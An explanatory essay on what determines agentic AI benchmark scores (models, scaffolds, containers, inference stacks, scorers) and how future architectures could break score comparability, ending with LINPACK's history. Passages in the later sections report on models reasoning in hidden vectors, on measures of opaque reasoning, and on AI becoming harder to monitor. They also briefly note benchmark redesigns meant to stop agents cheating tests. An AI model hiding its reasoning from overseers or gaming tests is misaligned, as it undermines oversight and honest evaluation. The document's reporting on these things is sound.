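# Future AI infrastructure and how benchmarks can stay comparable as it changes

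## What goes into a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for deciding whether an attempt at each task succeeded. An evaluator runs a model on all the tasks, counts the successes and reports a score, usually as a percentage. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers and safety teams use them to decide what to deploy. Nearly all of these uses depend on comparison, because a score of 60% means little unless it is compared with another model's score or one from last year.

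Most benchmarks for early language models consisted of questions with short answers. Many are now agentic, meaning that the model works through dozens of steps, running commands on a computer and reacting to the results. To do this, the model needs a scaffold (which many developers call a harness), the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a stopping rule. "Model" here means the trained network at a stated reasoning effort, a setting for how much the network computes before it answers. A model and a scaffold together form a system, and a score on an agentic benchmark measures the system, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains in its definitions. The set-up is everything in a run except the model and the tasks.

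Much of the evidence on agentic benchmarks comes from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from the issue trackers of open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed every problem. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories and requires larger repairs, averaging 107 lines across four files (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Terminal-Bench consists of hand-written tasks for an agent at a command line, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from source. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, the first version (May 2025) has 80 tasks and version 4.0 has 66.

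The two SWE-bench sets, Verified and Pro, are less trusted than they were. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores because many of the tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Both sets still work like typical benchmarks, and a small task from Verified is enough to show how.

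### One task from start to score

The task django-11099 is to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. An older version of Django checked each new username against a pattern that ended in `$`. In Python, `$` matches the end of a text but also the position just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end, in two places in one file.

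The task consists of the original issue report and the project's code from before the fix. The scaffold turns this into a prompt. One of the simplest scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, fills in two templates, one with general instructions and one with the issue report, and sends both to the model. Its core loop is about 100 lines of code, according to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025).

That message travels through the inference stack, which is the hardware, serving software and interface that connect the evaluator to the model. A server cuts the text into tokens (word fragments), runs the network on them and produces a reply one token at a time. It usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

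The reply contains a command for the shell, the program that accepts typed instructions. For the Django task, a sensible first command would search the code for the word "validator". The scaffold extracts the command and runs it in the execution environment, which here is a Docker container. A container is an isolated set of files and programs that behaves like a small separate computer, with its own limits on memory and processing. The search prints a file name. The scaffold adds that output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model might next print the file, then edit the two patterns, then run a few lines of Python to check that they no longer allow a line break.

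In EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, the model ends the loop by printing a fixed marker line followed by its patch (the list of lines changed). A limit may end the loop sooner. Deng and colleagues, for example, allowed every model at most 50 turns.

The scorer then applies the patch to the project inside a container and runs tests that the model never saw, as SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* describes. Some of these tests, such as a check that Django rejects a username ending in a line break, fail on the old code and should pass after the repair. Others passed before and must still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. The task counts as resolved only if every required test passes. The score on SWE-bench Verified is the percentage of its 500 tasks that are resolved, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

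If a task hits a technical failure, such as a container that doesn't start or a run that exceeds its time limit, it stays in the total but does not count as a success, just as if the repair were wrong. Some evaluators instead leave out tasks they cannot run, which lowers the total. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems.

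Terminal-Bench differs at the last step because many of its tasks don't produce a patch. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the agent in version 2.1 issues shell commands until it chooses to stop, and the tests then run in the same container on whatever the agent left there. Version 3.0 copies the finished files into a second container for testing. The Terminal-Bench team made this change to prevent many ways of cheating the tests, and it also makes it possible to regrade old attempts when a test changes.

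Every turn of such a loop involves chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that, across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, a score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Careful evaluators therefore repeat each task several times and report the average.

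### The layers, and what an evaluator can fix

The Django run passed through five layers. An evaluator controls them to very different degrees.

| Layer | In the Django example | What an evaluator can fix | What may escape control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The network that wrote the commands | Dated snapshot, reasoning effort, length of text it may take in | The developer may withdraw the snapshot |
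| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent | Version, prompts, tools, limits on turns and cost | Updates to a commercial scaffold whose code is closed |
| Execution environment | The container holding Django's code | Container image, processor and memory limits, time limit, network access | The content of the open web, if the agent may use it |
| Inference stack | The server and interface that returned the replies | Provider, interface, temperature where the provider allows it, maximum length of a reply | Hardware and software behind a commercial interface, and how busy it is |
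| Scorer | The hidden tests | Test files and their version, or the exact model that acts as judge | Undiscovered faults in the tests |

*No More, No Less* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench 2.1, is an example of how detailed a written record of a test setup can be. Its experiments ran on one server with two 96-core processors and 756 GB of memory, and the paper gives the versions of the operating system, Docker and Harbor, the program that manages the runs. Time limits ranged from 6 to 200 minutes, depending on the task. Every model ran in Terminus 2, a deliberately simple scaffold from the makers of the benchmark. The paper also specifies the GPT-5.5 snapshot (23 April 2026) and its reasoning effort (medium).

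Even this record has less detail about the inference stack. The researchers ran three models with openly available weights on their own cluster, so they could name the chips and the serving software. They reached the GPT, Claude and Gemini models through commercial interfaces, where an outsider can record the provider and the settings but not the machines. This matters for repeating the experiment later, because a container image will probably still run in three years if somebody keeps a copy, but a commercial model may no longer be available. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had to test a close substitute for GPT-3 because the original was no longer available.

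Each of these layers can affect the score. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone shifted GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-percentage-point gap in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the tightest and loosest limits on computing resources.

### A multiple-choice test for contrast

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, each with four answer options. The evaluator sends each question and its options in one message, the model replies once, and a short script finds the letter of the chosen answer in the reply. The model has no tools, agent loop or container. If the evaluator's computer is slow or short of memory, the run takes longer, but the score stays the same.

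Prompts still vary between implementations of the same benchmark. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that the prompt wording differed in several of them and that default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When it tried various prompts and temperatures on one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch could not distinguish these differences from chance. With 198 questions, a single score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points.

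A multiple-choice score is nearly independent of the execution environment, but it does depend on the inference stack. Some companies that host open models cut replies off early or returned errors, which Epoch counted as wrong answers in this experiment. One host did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

An agentic benchmark score depends partly on the machine that runs the test. Suppose an agent begins by installing a large software library. The installation succeeds in a container with plenty of memory, and the agent may go on to solve the task. Under a tight memory limit, the container runtime kills the container during installation and the attempt fails, even though the model, scaffold and task text are the same. An agent that wrote the few functions it needed itself would have passed under both limits.

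### Ability and difficulty

A percentage depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. To separate the strength of a system from the hardness of the tasks, statisticians use item response models, which come from the study of human examinations. The simplest has one number for each system and one for each task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises towards 100% the further ability exceeds difficulty, and falls towards zero the further difficulty exceeds ability. A system with ability 1 has chances of 73%, 50% and 12% on three tasks with difficulties 0, 1 and 3, so its expected score is 45%. A system with ability 2 has chances of 88%, 73% and 27% on the same tasks, for an expected score of 63%. Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties beforehand, so the analyst looks for the values that best fit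 a table of which systems passed which tasks.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and two scales fitted to separate sets of results have no common zero until something connects them.

The same property makes the effect of a change in set-up hard to interpret. Suppose a new scaffold makes each of the three tasks harder by 0.5. The first system's expected score drops from 45% to 36%, which is what a system with ability 0.5 would have scored in the old set-up. Nobody could tell from the new score alone whether the model was weaker or the conditions were worse. Real changes are less uniform. For example, a memory limit may ruin three tasks without affecting the rest.

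### The time horizon

METR uses a related model with a more tangible unit, the time people take to complete a task. A system's time horizon is how long people take on tasks at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from about a second to 30 hours.

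The calculation begins with people. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one success in an hour and another in four hours give a rating of two hours. For 21 tasks without such data the researchers estimated the time themselves. Next, AI systems attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt became a pass or a fail, and where a task had a graded score, the pass mark represented human performance. Finally the researchers fitted a curve for each system:

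P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the system's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of t replaces difficulty, and the logarithm of h replaces ability. With natural logarithms, β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The horizon for 80% success is then a quarter of the horizon for 50%. Kwa and colleagues found the 80% horizon to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in their data, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

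An ordinary item response model estimates difficulty from the AI systems' results. METR measures it separately, by how many minutes a task takes a person, so the scale has a meaning that doesn't depend on any one collection of models. The fit is looser, though, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, so the horizon is not, as people often assume, the length of time an AI can work unattended.

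A time horizon, like a percentage score, measures a model together with its set-up, because the model's success rates depend on the scaffold even though the time humans take on the tasks does not. METR picks a scaffold for each new model after trials on a small set of practice tasks, and limits tokens and time.

### Two questions about a changing set-up

The runs described above all use text commands, a container for each task, and a loop that calls one model. Developers chose this design because it worked with the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Later systems may need less of this infrastructure, or may work in ways it does not allow.

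An evaluator who wants to follow progress over several years therefore has to ask whether a benchmark's set-up will still resemble the one in which future systems do their work and, if not, what can keep the old and new scores comparable.

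## Which parts of today's infrastructure are likely to last

Since 2020, the way evaluators give tasks to language models has changed every year or two, while the underlying chips and type of network have changed much more slowly. Each change made some benchmarking habits unusable and left others usable, so this history is a good starting point for a forecast.

### Five ways of using a model since 2020

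GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, only continued text. Evaluators wrote out a few solved examples, added an unsolved one and looked at how the model continued. On multiple-choice questions, they often just compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D and counted the most likely letter as its answer, without having it write anything. If B had a probability of 12% and no other letter had more than 5%, the answer was B, even if the model would have written some other word.

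OpenAI replaced the unfinished text with a conversation when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its chat API opened in March 2023 without token probabilities, and many providers do not expose them today. Without them, evaluators had to let the model write an answer and then search the reply for a letter, as in the GPQA-Diamond example. This can give a different score from comparing the letters' probabilities, because a model may give the right letter the highest probability and still fail to state it in a form that the script finds.

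Tool calls followed in June 2023, allowing a model to return a structured request, such as a search query, for the evaluator's software to carry out. Until then, a set of factual questions had measured what a model retained from training. Once the model could look things up, the evaluator had to impose a "closed book" condition and record it.

OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) produced long stretches of reasoning before each answer. Reply limits of a few hundred tokens, which had been ample, cut such models off before they reached an answer. OpenAI also fixed o1's temperature, so evaluators could no longer follow the common practice of setting it to zero. A model with several levels of reasoning effort has a score for each level, so reporting a single number per model no longer made sense. Even where providers still exposed token probabilities, those for the first token after the question were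 now of little use for predicting the model's eventual answer.

Since coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex arrived in 2025, benchmark results have also depended on the container, the time limit and the scaffold.

The conventions for prompting and scoring each lasted one to three years. Throughout, models took in and produced tokens, ran on much the same kind of chip, and answered requests sent over a network. Some of the early models can no longer be re-run, but a request to a model in 2026 still looks a lot like one from 2023.

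### Chips and data centres

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, or on chips with a similar purpose, such as Google's TPUs. The main alternative is a chip designed only for inference, which means running a trained model. Groq sells access to such chips, whose main advantage is speed for a single user. Speeds above 1,000 tokens a second used to require inference-only chips, but a different kind of model now reaches such speeds on ordinary GPUs (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*).

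None of this changes how an evaluator sends a task. It does affect benchmarks with time limits in minutes, because a model that runs ten times faster can try many more things before the time is up.

A very large amount of equipment is already in place. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, forecast that the AI computing equipment in use worldwide in 2026 would have cost $1 trillion and would have a peak power demand of 38 gigawatts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project reviewed its own forecasts for 2025 and judged the growth of computing power to be mostly on pace, with a possible exception for the largest single training run.

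### Model architecture

Nearly all language models since GPT-3 are transformers. They use a mechanism called attention, which compares each new token with a stored entry for every earlier one. The store grows with the length of the text. The number of comparisons needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons.

**Hybrids.** Recurrent and state-space layers avoid this cost by keeping a fixed-size summary, which they update with each token. They use less memory but cannot look up a particular earlier word, so developers combine them with attention layers in hybrid models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 documented model releases as hybrid or not. Hybrids were none of the 6 releases from 2022–2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to 22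 September.

Their definition of a hybrid is broad enough to include models that merely combine attention over the whole text with attention over nearby words. By a narrower measure, five of the eleven high-performing models they list with openly available weights have recurrent layers, including Kimi K3, which uses three for every attention layer. All eleven keep some way of looking up individual tokens. Developers also move both toward and away from hybrids. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, went from a hybrid back to full attention, and then to a mixture of full and selective attention.

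Hybrids are already replacing pure transformers among open models. This has hardly affected benchmarks, because hybrids take in and return tokens through the same interface.

**Diffusion.** A diffusion model makes a larger difference. It starts with a block of random or blank tokens and revises the whole block over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. By late 2026 Inception was selling one commercially (Mercury 2), and Google and NVIDIA had released open ones. Google DeepMind made its version by retraining an ordinary model, Gemma 4, and the result can still write token by token. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) therefore offers an unusually clean comparison:

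| | DiffusionGemma, in blocks of 256 tokens | DiffusionGemma, token by token | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

Gemma 4's speed reflects a technique that drafts a few tokens ahead and then checks them. The first two columns show results from the same weights, but their AIME scores differ by 15 points. An evaluator who recorded only the model's name would not know why.

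Diffusion models also have their own effort setting, the number of passes. In one experiment that Kuleshov and colleagues summarise, going from 1,024 to 4,096 passes raised a measure of text quality from 0.40 to 0.66, compared with 0.76 for a model that writes token by token. They also say that nobody has yet trained a diffusion model at the scale of the leading models. Researchers generally can't compute the exact probability of a text under these models, so they calculate a bound on it. This would make it even harder to score models by answer probability, which chat interfaces had already made difficult.

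**Recurrent depth.** An ordinary transformer passes each token through a stack of different layers once. A recurrent-depth or "looped" transformer sends it through the same layers several times:

h(r+1) = F(h(r)), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

Here h(r) is the model's internal vector after r rounds, F is the shared block of layers, and R is the number of rounds. Adding rounds increases computation without adding weights to store.

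Looped models have shown real but uneven benefits. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison between a model that ran a 12-layer block twice and one that ran 24 separate layers once, both trained on the same amount of text. The looped model did better on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but worse at predicting ordinary text (a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, where lower is better). *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its looped models beat ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of computation. Researchers can also add loops to an existing model, though in *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026), scores levelled off beyond five loops, at three times the original computation.

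One leading commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, may work this way. The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that it uses recurrent depth, according to *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, an explainer from the company Tosea. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka treats the claims about its architecture as rumours.

### Reasoning in text or in internal vectors

Current reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Each token they write is the only thing they can pass from the end of one round of computation to the start of the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, while a vector of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. *AI 2027* proposes the name "neuralese" for reasoning in which the model feeds such vectors back into itself, and estimates that the vectors could transmit over 1,000 times more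 information than tokens.

Recurrent depth is a limited version of this, because the model loops on internal vectors for a while but then has to write a token. One proposed measure of the difference is opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines as the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something a person could read. If each layer counts as one step, a 60-layer transformer can take about 60 steps before it writes a token, or 240 if it loops through all of its layers four times. If it could feed vectors back to itself a thousand times without writing anything, it could take 60,000 steps. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

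Small research models already reason in vectors, with mixed results. Coconut, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, replaces some written reasoning with internal "thoughts". *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites several studies in which accuracy changed little when researchers removed these thoughts or swapped them between questions. This suggests that the model was getting its answers some other way. In the paper's own model, blanking out the thoughts did reduce accuracy.

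Larger models have become better at solving problems without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on mathematics problems with no written working allowed. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve those that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. This result fits the reports of recurrent depth but does not confirm them, since a larger or better-trained model without recurrent depth might also improve.

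The main effect on benchmarks would be that token counts no longer measure a model's effort well. A limit of 50,000 tokens restricts a model that has to write out its reasoning, but does little to limit one that can do thousands of unwritten steps between tokens.

### Fixed weights or learning during use

A model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) normally stay fixed after training. Anything the model learns while working on a task is lost unless the scaffold saves it, for instance in a file of notes. Weights could instead keep changing, as in *AI 2027*, where the leading company updates its best model every day from January 2027.

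Providers still sell dated snapshots, but they replace them more often than they used to, so evaluators have less time to repeat a test on the same snapshot. The AI Futures Project thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably successive continuations of one base model. Updating a model between releases in this way is still very different from having it learn during use.

If weights did change during use, many of the statistical methods used in benchmarking would need revision. Evaluators treat tasks as separate trials, so they can ignore the order of tasks and average five runs of the same task. But if running the benchmark also trained the model on it, the model might do better on task 2 after doing task 1, and its fifth attempt at a task would no longer be comparable with its first.

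### Teams and tools

Commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code let a main agent start helpers, each with its own conversation. Even a small gain from adding helpers can change a ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which adding one helper for searching code raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

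Simple limits, such as a cap on turns, are ambiguous when applied to a team of agents. Under the 50-turn limit that Deng and colleagues set, a main agent with four helpers could take either 50 turns in total or 50 each, for a total of 250. Evaluators who want one limit for both single agents and teams need a measure such as total cost or total computation.

The tools look more stable. The shell and the file system are decades older than language models, and some scaffolds have been moving towards them and away from tools made specially for AI. In one case from Zhang and colleagues' collection, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. One company's result on its own tasks doesn't show that fewer tools are always better, but it is consistent with the good results of mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell.

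Agents' use of browsers is less certain to last. An agent that books a train ticket has to use a website designed for a person with a mouse, unless the railway offers a programming interface. Many companies now provide such interfaces for agents, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. If agents come to do most of their work through these interfaces, a benchmark of clicking and scrolling will measure a skill that few people need them to have.

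### The case for continuity

The argument that future systems will run on something like today's infrastructure has four premises, and they support different layers.

**Sunk investment.** Companies that have spent heavily on GPUs and data centres have a reason to keep using them, because an existing GPU costs its owner only power and upkeep, while a new type of chip has to earn back its full price. The money already spent is not itself a reason. The difference in cost favours models that run on GPUs for as long as the present stock is useful. However, chips become outdated within several years, and power lines and buildings would serve other chips just as well. The investment is therefore good evidence about the hardware but no evidence about which prompts, scaffolds or tools will last.

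Sara Hooker's 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. The transformer, for example, suits GPUs because it processes all the words of a text at once during training, which keeps the GPU fully occupied. Older recurrent networks had to read the text word by word.

Kuleshov and colleagues use the same argument against today's models. Writing one token at a time leaves much of a GPU idle, so they expect diffusion to win out for inference because it suits the hardware better, as the transformer did for training. Google DeepMind's own measurements give some reason to doubt this, because DiffusionGemma's advantage is greatest when a chip serves one user. At about 32 simultaneous requests, the ordinary model starts to produce more text in total, because the extra users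 already fill the idle capacity. A large provider therefore has less to gain from diffusion than a person running a model at home.

Hooker's argument also helps explain why neuralese has been slow to arrive. *AI 2027* notes that a model which feeds vectors from one token to the next has to process its training text one token at a time, and so loses the transformer's main advantage. Recurrent depth largely avoids this problem because all the tokens can go through each loop together. The hardware lottery therefore favours any architecture that keeps GPUs busy, which arguably includes hybrids, diffusion models and looped models as well as transformers.

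Most programs, websites and documents are designed for human users, and agents have to work with what exists. Agents will probably keep using files and shells, because replacing them would mean rewriting a vast amount of working software. This is less certain for today's websites, whose owners can add an interface for agents without removing the one for people.

Models have been trained on enormous numbers of shell commands and Python programs, so a new tool starts at a disadvantage. Developers can also train a model inside their own scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from 18 models in several scaffolds and suspect that Anthropic benefits from training Claude in Claude Code, though they say their data cannot prove it. If they are right, each developer's tools will change slowly but become less like other developers' tools. That would preserve continuity across one company's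 models but make companies harder to compare.

### The case for change

Algorithms have improved faster than almost anything else in AI. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better inference algorithms alone cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year. At that rate, a method that looks marginal today could be standard within two or three years. Yet most of the progress since 2020 has still relied on the same basic combination of transformers, tokens and GPUs, so fast improvement makes a change of infrastructure easier but not inevitable.

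Models that write their own scaffolds threaten fixed set-ups more directly. In the usual loop, one agent attempts a set of tasks with the current scaffold, a second agent reads the records of those attempts and edits the scaffold's code, and the first agent tries again. *Self-Harness*, from June 2026, gives both jobs to the same model. The model looks for patterns in its failures, proposes small changes to address them, and keeps a change only if tests show that it has not broken what worked before.

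The researchers tried this with three models on three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified. All nine combinations improved, both on the tasks that the model had learned from and on tasks held back, as *Self-Harness* (2026) reports. The largest relative gain was 132%, which would take a success rate of 25% to 58%. Two other projects found sizeable effects:

- In *HarnessCompass* (2026), five rounds of automatic editing raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5.4 from 54% to 66%.
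- In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for the small GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these it beat the much larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four benchmarks. A scaffold based on human design still did better where the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed rules.

Engineers still write most scaffolds, according to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), and an agent that edits scaffolds usually runs in one that people designed. A scaffold edited to suit one benchmark may also be of little use elsewhere. Even so, these results make it doubtful that a scaffold will remain a fixed piece of software with a version number. A future system may write its own scaffold shortly before an evaluation, or after seeing the first few tasks.

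The last argument for change is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

### Will stronger models need less scaffolding?

If they will, evaluators could look forward to simpler set-ups that last longer. Researchers disagree, partly because they mean different things by "need".

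One side points to *Beyond the Model* (2026), in which elaborate scaffolds improved on mini-SWE-agent by less as models got stronger. This trend suggests that models will eventually do by themselves what scaffolds now do for them. Early scaffolds told models to think step by step and repaired badly formatted commands, but reasoning models already seldom need either.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, observe that as Anthropic's models improved, the company redesigned the components of Claude Code rather than removing them. They argue that better models cannot make the scaffold unnecessary, because a model sees only the text that the scaffold puts in front of it and remembers only what the scaffold brings back. Future models might make tools as they need them, but Gundlach and colleagues think it more likely that scaffolds will stay as important as they are now or become more so.

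*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) adds a theoretical argument on this side. It starts with a trained model and a scaffold that calls it repeatedly and backtracks after mistakes. The question is whether a second model of the same size could learn to produce the combined behaviour by itself. The paper shows that a model able to carry out every step may be unable to represent the whole procedure. A larger model, or one that could reason for longer, might manage it, so the result does not settle what happens as models grow. But it does mean that the benefit of a scaffold is not always a sign of poor training.

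The shrinking gains are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from SWE-bench Verified, where strong models already solve most tasks and scaffolds have little room to help. The pattern may be different on longer and harder work. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of automatic scaffold design, distinguishes short problems, where extra structure mainly makes up for the model's weaknesses, from complex ones, where it lets strong models do more.

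Scaffolds will most likely lose the parts that tell a model how to think and keep the parts that connect it to the world by running commands, storing results, starting helpers, and enforcing permissions and limits. Evaluators can expect to need scaffolds in 2030, but the prompts in them will probably not resemble those of 2026.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Older forecasts of AI progress were more accurate about hardware than software. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model and Tom Davidson's 2023 model came close on company spending and the price of computing power, but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress turned out to be about 200% a year, which means efficiency tripled annually. This assessment comes from a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

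Kokotajlo has a longer forecasting record than most. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) is about his essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he expected programmers to chain prompted models into "bureaucracies" that could run errands on the web, which is a fair description of an agent in a scaffold. He and his co-authors calculated that the quantities forecast in *AI 2027* were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best result was 74.5%.

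Their forecast about neuralese is still open. As far as they knew, no leading company had put it into its best models, but they predicted that its benefits would look much better relative to its drawbacks by April 2027. In the scenario, the leading company adopts it in March 2027. If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are correct, one leading developer has already taken a step in that direction. But Astra, as described, still writes tokens between its loops, while the models in the scenario reason in long chains of vectors. A competing forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicts that language models will still reason in text in 2027. Both forecasts could be partly right if models do more internal computation between tokens but still write out a chain of reasoning.

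According to a comment in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo has suggested odds of perhaps 8% a year for a breakthrough, such as neuralese or continual learning, large enough to produce superhuman programmers within a year or two. At a constant 8% a year, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. Smaller changes of architecture are more likely, and some have already happened. For a benchmark series meant to run until 2031, a one-in-three chance of the larger breakthrough is worth planning for but doesn't justify abandoning the present design.

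The lifetimes in the table are rough judgements based mostly on what has survived since 2020, and less on predictions about methods that nobody has yet used in a leading model.

| Layer | Likely lifetime | Benchmark assumption that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Ten years or more for GPU-like hardware in large data centres; two or three for each generation of chips | A time limit in minutes allows a similar amount of work from one year to the next |
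| Attention as part of the architecture | At least five years, increasingly in hybrids | The model can look up any detail in a long prompt |
| Writing one token at a time | Three to five years as the norm; diffusion models already offer an alternative | Token probabilities exist and describe the answer; the name of the model is enough to identify how it generates text |
| Reasoning as readable text | One to three years in its present form | Token limits restrict how much a model can reason; reviewers can follow how it reached an answer |
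| Fixed weights | Two to five years for the leading commercial models | Tasks are independent, their order does not matter, and repeated runs can be averaged |
| One agent per task | Already ending | A limit on turns means the same for every system |
| Shell and files | Ten years or more | Tests can judge an agent by the files it leaves behind |
| Websites designed for people | Five years or more, with individual pages changing every few months | Skill at clicking and scrolling reflects useful work |
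| A particular scaffold | Six months to two years; some kind of scaffold indefinitely | The scaffold stays the same during a comparison and favours no model |

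## How computer benchmarks coped with new machines

Computer engineers have had to compare new machines with old ones since the 1970s, even when the two had almost nothing in common. They tried several methods of keeping scores meaningful, and the best-known benchmarks have run long enough to show how well each method worked.

### LINPACK: a fixed problem and a free method

LINPACK is a library of Fortran routines for linear algebra. *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) describes the benchmark of the same name as "in some sense, an accident". The benchmark was originally meant to help the library's users estimate how long their own calculations would take.

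The task is to solve n linear equations with n unknowns, whose coefficients form an n × n table. The first version, from 1977, set n at 100. At 8 bytes per number, the table took up 80 kB, which fitted into all the machines of the time, according to slides by Dongarra. Testers had to run the Fortran code unchanged and could adjust only the settings of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions.

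The standard solution method takes about 2n³/3 + 2n² arithmetic operations, or 687,000 when n is 100. The fastest computer in the November 2026 ranking, China's LineShine, performs 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate it would finish the 1977 problem in 0.3 trillionths of a second, about one two-thousandth of a tick of its processors' clocks, which is too short for any timer to give a useful score.

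Dongarra loosened the rules in two steps. The 1986 version raised n to 1,000 and let testers write their own program in any language. Netlib's *LINPACK Benchmark Ax=b* specifies that the score still had to use the standard method's operation count, so programs earned no credit for needless arithmetic. The 1991 version also let testers choose n. The TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest computers published twice a year since June 1993, uses this version, and most entrants run it with a program called HPL (High-Performance Linpack). TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* confirms that users may scale the problem and optimise the software. The type of problem, the precision, the counting formula and the check on the answer stay the same.

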